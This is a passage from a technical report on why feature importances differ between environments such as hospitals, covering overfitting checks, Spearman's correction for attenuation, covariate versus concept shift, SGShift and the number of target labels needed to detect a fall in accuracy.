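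DIRM also improved prediction on new studies in a separate experiment. Bellot and van der Schaar used the five studies with more than 500 patients and roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. They removed age from the data to create a hidden factor, trained on four studies and tested on the fifth. DIRM's average accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary training. The standard deviations are about one point, but they appear to describe variation between random seeds, so they don't show how much the gain would vary between studies.

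The paper doesn't report how well the models from the 100 random pairs predicted survival in other studies. The prediction experiment also used networks with two hidden layers, while the models in the feature experiment had none. So we can't tell whether the models with more reproducible features predicted better. DIRM may have improved both reproducibility and prediction without one causing the other (own assessment).

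### When stability becomes a training target

If stable explanations went with good predictions, developers might try to improve a model by training it to have stable explanations. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar way to train image classifiers. For each training image, the method finds a tiny change to the pixels that makes the model's error as large as possible. It then penalises differences between the original and altered images in the model's prediction and in its Grad-CAM map, which marks the regions that mattered to the prediction.

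Another penalty makes each map more like a grayscale copy of the image, an easily obtained substitute for a human-drawn outline of the object. The method also trains on blends of images from the same class. It encourages stability under tiny perturbations but doesn't compare explanations between domains, as a test for distribution shift would.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer on VLCS, which has five object classes in four collections of photographs. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others. The next table shows the average of the three results for each training collection (own calculation).

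| Trained on | Ordinary training | Explanation-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 36.9% | 41.3% |
| LabelMe | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| SUN09 | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| VOC2007 | 72.8% | 79.1% |

The new method beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 combinations and scored 4.4 points higher on average across all 12 (own calculation). Comparisons with two other methods, DRE and SGDrop, are less reliable, because each one's results repeat three figures with the training and test collections swapped, probably through a copying error. This matters most for DRE, which encourages similar explanations across data distributions and is therefore the closest of these methods to training for stability between environments.

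It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from consistent explanations. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their method to see what each contributed, but they measured the effect only within each collection and never removed the consistency penalty on its own (own observation).

For models trained on Caltech101, replacing the grayscale copies used to guide the model with human-labelled maps raised accuracy on VOC2007 from 46.6% to 56.8%. Adding heavy noise to the guide maps lowered it to 41.0%, below the 48.0% from ordinary training. (The caption gives VOC2007 as the training set, but the figures match training on Caltech101.) Guiding the model to the right part of the image may well matter more than keeping its explanations consistent (own inference).

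The Caltech101 model also shows that stability under tiny perturbations can reveal little about accuracy in a new domain. It correctly classified 99.7% of new Caltech101 images, and 98.2% of them after an attack on their pixels, but only 38.2% of LabelMe images.

To explain why their method should help with transfer, Chen and colleagues assume that an image divides into an object and a background, and that the label depends only on the object. They then derive a limit on how much a prediction can change when only the background changes. In the two-worlds example, the input doesn't change, so the predictions are stable, but they are all wrong in World 2 (own observation).

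Chen and colleagues warn that their assumptions may fail when the causal features for a label differ between domains. Forcing explanations to stay stable could then bias the model towards features that don't transfer. For example, pneumonia might usually appear as a dense patch in part of the lung at one hospital and as a diffuse haze at another. A model trained to rely consistently on dense patches would have stable explanations but miss many cases at the second hospital (own example).

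Training for stability also makes a stability score harder to interpret. A model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer for every input, because its feature importances are zero in every environment. An alarm threshold set using ordinary models may not work for models trained to be stable (own observation).

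## How to separate overfitting from a change in supervision

Feature importances may differ between two environments because of overfitting, interchangeable features, a change in the inputs or a change in P(y | x). The next table compares the main cases. In the CRISPR rows, "importance" means the correlation between a feature and the weak label. The last column is this report's own assessment.

| Case | Kept the same | Target labels needed | Did importance change? | Did prediction fail? | Best-supported cause |
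|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR, two cell lines (Shoeibi and colleagues) | Label values | Weak labels | Somewhat | Slightly | Different input-label relationship, reason unclear |
| CRISPR, two dates (Shoeibi and colleagues) | Label values | Weak labels | Yes | Yes | Different input-label relationship, perhaps because the label contains the Day 2 input |
| Product of two inputs (*Explanation Shift*) | Model and input-label relationship | None | Yes | Not measured, but unlikely | Covariate shift |
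| Boston hospitals (Ren and colleagues) | Outcome and model type | Yes | Yes, with one reversed sign | Slightly | Probably a different input-label relationship |
| South Korean hospitals (Lee and colleagues) | Outcome | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Features that can replace each other |
| 100 random splits (Gan and colleagues) | Dataset and method | No target | Often | No target | Sampling noise |
| 48 image classifiers (Banerjee and colleagues) | Random seed | None | To varying degrees | To varying degrees | Unclear, because training method and architecture also varied |
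| Addition in Gemma (Sun) | Model and rules of addition | Yes | Yes | For some lengths | Change in the inputs |
| Two worlds (invented) | Model and inputs | None | No | Completely | Reversed labels |

The strongest evidence for a change in P(y | x) in a real dataset comes from the two CRISPR dates. But Shoeibi and colleagues had only one sequencing sample per environment, so they could not measure how much their statistic varies when the environment stays the same. This variation is easy to measure with patient records, and should be measured first.

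### The reliability ceiling

A researcher with labelled patients from two hospitals, A and B, can proceed as follows (own suggestion):

1. Split each hospital's patients at random into two halves.
2. Fit the same type of model to each of the four halves and compute its importances.
3. Correlate the two sets of importances from the same hospital. This gives a reliability ceiling for each hospital.
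4. Correlate the sets from different hospitals.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, published a correction in 1904 that combines these numbers. It divides the agreement between hospitals by the geometric mean of the two ceilings:

corrected agreement = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB)

To see why this works, suppose each estimated importance is the value that unlimited data would give, t, plus random noise, e. The estimates are then a = t_A + e_A at one hospital and b = t_B + e_B at the other. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, it adds nothing to the covariance of a and b on average, but it does increase their variances. Therefore

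corr(a, b) = corr(t_A, t_B) · √(r_AA · r_BB)

where r_AA is Var(t_A)/Var(a), which is also the correlation to expect between two separate samples from hospital A. Dividing by the square root leaves the correlation between the noise-free importances.

Suppose the agreement between two hospitals is 0.52 and the ceilings are 0.55 and 0.60. The corrected agreement is 0.52/0.574, or 0.91, so most of the disagreement is estimation noise, and the two hospitals' importances would be nearly the same with unlimited data. At another pair of hospitals, the uncorrected agreement is almost the same, 0.50, but the ceilings are 0.95 and 0.92. The corrected agreement is 0.50/0.935, or 0.53, so the importances would differ even with unlimited data (own examples).

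The correction depends on several assumptions, and breaking them can reverse the conclusion.

The correlations are comparable only if they all come from samples of the same size. If the 0.52 came from models trained on all the patients and the ceilings came from half-size samples, the ceilings are too low. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives estimates of 0.71 and 0.75 for the ceilings at full size. The corrected agreement is then 0.71, which suggests a moderate real difference (own calculation).

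The samples from one hospital must not share patients. For estimates that behave like averages, overlapping samples such as Gan and colleagues' 70% splits would raise the ceilings in the first example from 0.55 and 0.60 to about 0.87 and 0.88. The corrected agreement would then be 0.60, and a researcher would mistake noise for a real difference (own calculation). Bootstrap samples have a similar problem.

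The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation, approximate for rank correlations, and does not apply to the Jaccard index or total variation distance. It also needs a reasonable number of features. With ten features, the 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the noise is well behaved. Moving the 0.52 down or up by one standard error would change the corrected agreement to 0.56 or 1.25 (own calculation). A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but this estimate can when the ceilings are low.

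The correction removes random noise but not a bias that the importance method has at both hospitals. Gan and colleagues distinguish stability (getting similar results from perturbed data) from reliability (getting results close to the truth). A high ceiling is evidence only of stability.

### Checks for overfitting

A low ceiling may come from an overfitted model or from correlated features that leave the predictions almost unaffected. The researcher has to look at prediction errors to tell which.

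Overfitting and supervision drift can also occur together. In the earlier regression, only one of the 40 uncorrelated features matters. Its coefficient is 0.5 at the source hospital, and here we assume it is −0.5 at the target. The next table gives the average squared error, where the best possible value is 1. The ridge figures use the penalty that is best for the source hospital and a large-sample approximation (own calculations).

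| Model | Training patients | Error on new source patients | Error on target patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 50 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary regression | 500 | 1.09 | 2.09 |
| Ridge regression | 50 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ridge regression | 500 | 1.06 | 1.81 |
| Average outcome for everyone | – | 1.25 | 1.25 |

**Error on new source patients** is the most useful check, because it involves no change of environment. Ordinary regression fails it badly when trained on 50 patients. When trained on 500, its error at its own hospital is almost the best possible, so overfitting can't explain its error of 2.09 at the target. A poor score on new source patients doesn't always mean overfitting. The Boston readmission models scored poorly at their home hospitals, but they had only eight inputs and thousands of patients, so the inputs probably contain little information about readmission (own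 assessment). A model with uninformative inputs does badly even on its training patients, whereas an overfitted model does much better on those than on new ones.

In the CRISPR study, XGBoost used 800 trees of up to six levels, while ridge regression had only two weights, yet XGBoost had a slightly higher R² on held-out transcripts. It therefore shows no sign of having overfitted the training transcripts. However, the held-out transcripts came from the same cell culture, so this check would miss a model that had learned measurement error specific to that culture (own observation).

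More source data reduces overfitting but does not correct a rule that is wrong for the target. Ordinary regression's error on target patients falls from 6.4 to 2.09, and would level off at 2 with unlimited source data. For ridge regression, more data raises the target error because the model learns the source hospital's rule more fully. If target error rises while source error falls, overfitting is not the main problem.

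**Stronger regularisation** is harder to interpret because it can reduce the target error even when there is drift. With 50 patients, changing from ordinary to ridge regression cuts the target error from 6.4 to 1.4. Ridge also shrinks the useful feature's average coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.1, which reduces the harm from having the wrong sign, so the lower error doesn't show that overfitting was the whole problem.

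**Fitting other model classes** helps show whether the failure is specific to one type of model. If a linear model and a forest both predict well for new source patients but fail at the target, their failures probably share a cause, as they do for the three model types in the CRISPR study. That cause could still be covariate shift or the way the researchers built the label. If only the forest fails, the problem may be how trees extrapolate, as in the example with swapped input ranges.

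**Known noise features** test the importances directly. The researcher adds copies of some columns with values shuffled among the patients, refits the model and sees where the copies rank. A real feature that ranks below several shuffled copies has no meaningful rank, so a change in its rank between hospitals isn't evidence of anything. This check can't detect the noise that makes two correlated blood tests swap places, because the shuffled columns aren't correlated with the real ones.

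The next table combines these checks with the ceiling and the corrected agreement (own suggestion).

| Ceilings | Error on new source patients | Corrected agreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much higher than training error | Uncertain | Overfitting, which may hide a real difference |
| Low | Close to training error | Near 1 | Features that can replace each other, or too little data to rank them |
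| High | Close to training error | Low | A real difference in importance |
| High | Close to training error | Near 1 | No difference in importance, though signs may have reversed if the researcher compared only magnitudes |

In the first row, the researcher should fix the overfitting and then repeat the comparison, because an overfitted model can't show whether the hospitals differ.

### When a real difference is still covariate shift

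A real difference in importance does not establish that P(y | x) has changed. Suppose the severity of a side effect follows the same rule at both hospitals:

y = x₁ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 1)

Here x₂ could be the level of a drug that does no harm below 1. At the source hospital, both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only x₁ matters. At the target, x₂ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and its effect is three times that of x₁. The normalised importances change from (1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75), and with enough patients the ceilings would be close to 1.

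The source model, which has learned to predict x₁, also fails, with an average squared error of 3 at the target, compared with 0.83 for always predicting the target's average outcome. The importances changed and the predictions failed, even though this is pure covariate shift (own example).

Labels from both hospitals would not show whether the drug had always been harmful when x₂ is above 1 or became harmful only at the new hospital, because no source patient has x₂ above 1 and no target patient has x₂ below 1. To tell these apart, the researcher needs patients with similar inputs from both hospitals. They can then test whether adding the hospital to the model's inputs improves its predictions. If it does, P(y | x) differs between the hospitals, as long as the model is flexible enough to fit the true curve (own suggestion).

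Banerjee and colleagues produced something close to pure covariate shift in images. They used an image generator to change pictures gradually from the style of a painting to that of a photograph while keeping the subject and pose, so the correct labels did not change. The alignment between circuits for the painted and altered images still fell steadily as the style changed, in all four network architectures.

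*Explanation Shift* also distinguishes between types of data, treating covariate shift as a more natural assumption for recognising animals than for predicting purchases from a table of customer data. What a dog looks like stays much the same from one image collection to another, but people's buying habits changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In Shoeibi and colleagues' data, the percentile ranks have almost the same distribution in both cell lines, but their correlation with the label differs. By the same argument as for the two dates, P(y | x) must therefore differ for this input (own observation). Shoeibi and colleagues, however, write that the shift between the cell lines consists mainly of covariate differences.

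### Finding the features whose effect changed

With labelled target cases, a researcher can look for a change in P(y | x) directly instead of inferring it from importances. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called SGShift for this. (Concept shift is the general term for a change in P(y | x), whether or not the labels are weak.)

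SGShift freezes the source model h and adds a correction:

g(E[y | x]) = h(x) + Σ δⱼxⱼ

The function g puts the average outcome on the scale that the model uses, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The method chooses the coefficients δⱼ to minimise

average loss on target cases + λ Σ |δⱼ|

The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A nonzero coefficient suggests that the feature's relationship with the outcome has changed. For example, if the rule is 2x₁ + x₂ at the source and −2x₁ + x₂ at the target, the correction is −4x₁. Comparing importance magnitudes would show no difference (own example).

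This can work with few target labels because only the correction has to be simple. The source model can be as complicated as the data require. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is of order

a · log K / n

where a is the number of coefficients that really differ from zero, K is the total number and n is the number of target cases. Adding irrelevant features therefore costs little.

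SGShift-A, one of two variants that address the problems in this section, is for a source model that fits poorly to begin with. It learns one correction shared by both environments and another for the target alone, and penalises the shared one less so that errors common to both are not attributed to the target. To deal with overfitting, this step should use source cases that the model did not train on. An ordinary regression's errors on its own training cases are uncorrelated with every feature, so those cases would show no need for a correction (own observation).

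SGShift-K is a more careful version of the check with noise features because it accounts for correlations between features, which shuffled columns do not. It adds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. It selects a feature only if the feature's coefficient is clearly larger than the knockoff's.

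To test the method, Lyu and colleagues used real patient data from three datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew which features had changed. The tasks were predicting readmission of diabetes patients, hospitalisation with COVID-19 and the cost of treating critically ill patients in the SUPPORT2 dataset. The next table gives the AUROC for identifying the changed features when only a few had changed and the source model differed in type from the model that generated the outcomes.

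| Method | Diabetes | COVID-19 | SUPPORT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in SHAP values | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SGShift | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SGShift-A | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first row is a refitted-model comparison, which ranks features by how much their Shapley values differ between the two models. The result is well above 0.5, so differences in importance contain information about which relationships changed, but SGShift-K performs better with the same labels.

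On SUPPORT2, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features with 100 target cases and over 85% with 500, while wrongly flagging 5% of the unchanged features. Choosing a definite list of features is harder than ranking them. With a formal limit on false discoveries, SGShift-K found 91% of the changed features on SUPPORT2 but only 21% on the diabetes data.

The artificial changes may also have been easier to find than real ones. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues changed the coefficients of the affected features by 3. For a standardised feature in a yes-or-no task, this multiplies the odds by about 20 for each standard deviation (own calculation).

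### What SGShift shows in real data

On the original outcomes, corrections that used less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance in all three datasets. Lyu and colleagues also found 87 cases in which an income model did worse in a new US state. Sparse corrections recovered the lost performance in all of them, and many used under 5% of the features.

These results do not prove that P(y | x) changed. In the drug example, a correction of 3(x₂ − 1) recovers all the lost performance, although the rule is the same at both hospitals (own observation).

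Lyu and colleagues tried to rule out covariate shift by giving more weight to source cases that resembled target cases. This recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, so they concluded that covariate shift alone cannot explain the losses. But they suggest the samples were probably too small for the weighting to work well, which weakens that conclusion. In the drug example, weighting would recover nothing, because no source patient has a harmful drug level (own observation).

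For COVID-19, the source patients were diagnosed before 2022 and the target patients in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The top feature was respiratory failure, and its correction was negative, meaning it raised the risk of hospitalisation less than before. Lyu and colleagues note that this fits other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. A change in how doctors recorded respiratory failure could produce the same correction (own observation), and Lyu and colleagues leave separating measurement drift from other causes to future work.

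Lyu and colleagues' study of lupus, an autoimmune disease, shows why the overfitting checks should come first. They trained XGBoost on the activity of 1,000 genes in 149 Europeans, some healthy and some with lupus. The AUROC was 1.0 for Europeans and 0.84 for 107 Asians, and SGShift-K attributed the difference to six genes. The study does not make clear whether the AUROC of 1.0 was measured on the same people the model was trained on. If it was, a perfect score is unsurprising with so many genes and so few people, and overfitting could account for much of the drop. Measuring the AUROC on Europeans left out of training would show whether it does (own observation).

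### What 100 target labels can show

Before looking for the features responsible, a researcher can use target labels to find out whether the model has failed at all. This takes surprisingly few. If a model is right for 70 of 100 randomly chosen target patients, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. If the model's accuracy on new source patients was 80%, this is good evidence of a fall.

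If accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, a one-sided test at the 5% level on a sample of 100 would detect the fall only about 70% of the time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% probability takes about 420 labels (own calculations). These samples are still small compared with the roughly 2,700 patients needed for a stable ranking of the two correlated blood tests.

Labels also remove the obstacle in the two-worlds proof, since a single label would be enough to tell the worlds apart.

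The sample has to be random. If the hospital labels only the patients whose outcomes it learns first, such as those who return within a week, the model's accuracy on them may be quite different from its accuracy on all patients. The labels must also measure what the model's users care about, which weak labels may not.

The same 100 patients can help show whether a change in record-keeping caused the fall. The researcher labels each patient twice, once under the target hospital's rule and once under the source hospital's. If the model's accuracy is 70% under the target hospital's rule and 80% under the source hospital's, the difference in labelling rules accounts for the whole fall. If it is 70% under both, something else caused the fall, perhaps a change in the patients, their treatment or how the inputs were measured.

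This comparison is more precise than one between two separate samples, because only the patients with conflicting labels affect it. If 14 of 100 patients have conflicting labels and the model agrees with the source hospital's rule for 12 of them, its accuracy differs by ten points between the two sets of labels. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time (own example). For the Boston readmission models, someone could make this comparison by contacting 100 discharged patients and asking whether they had been readmitted to any hospital, including those outside the health system.
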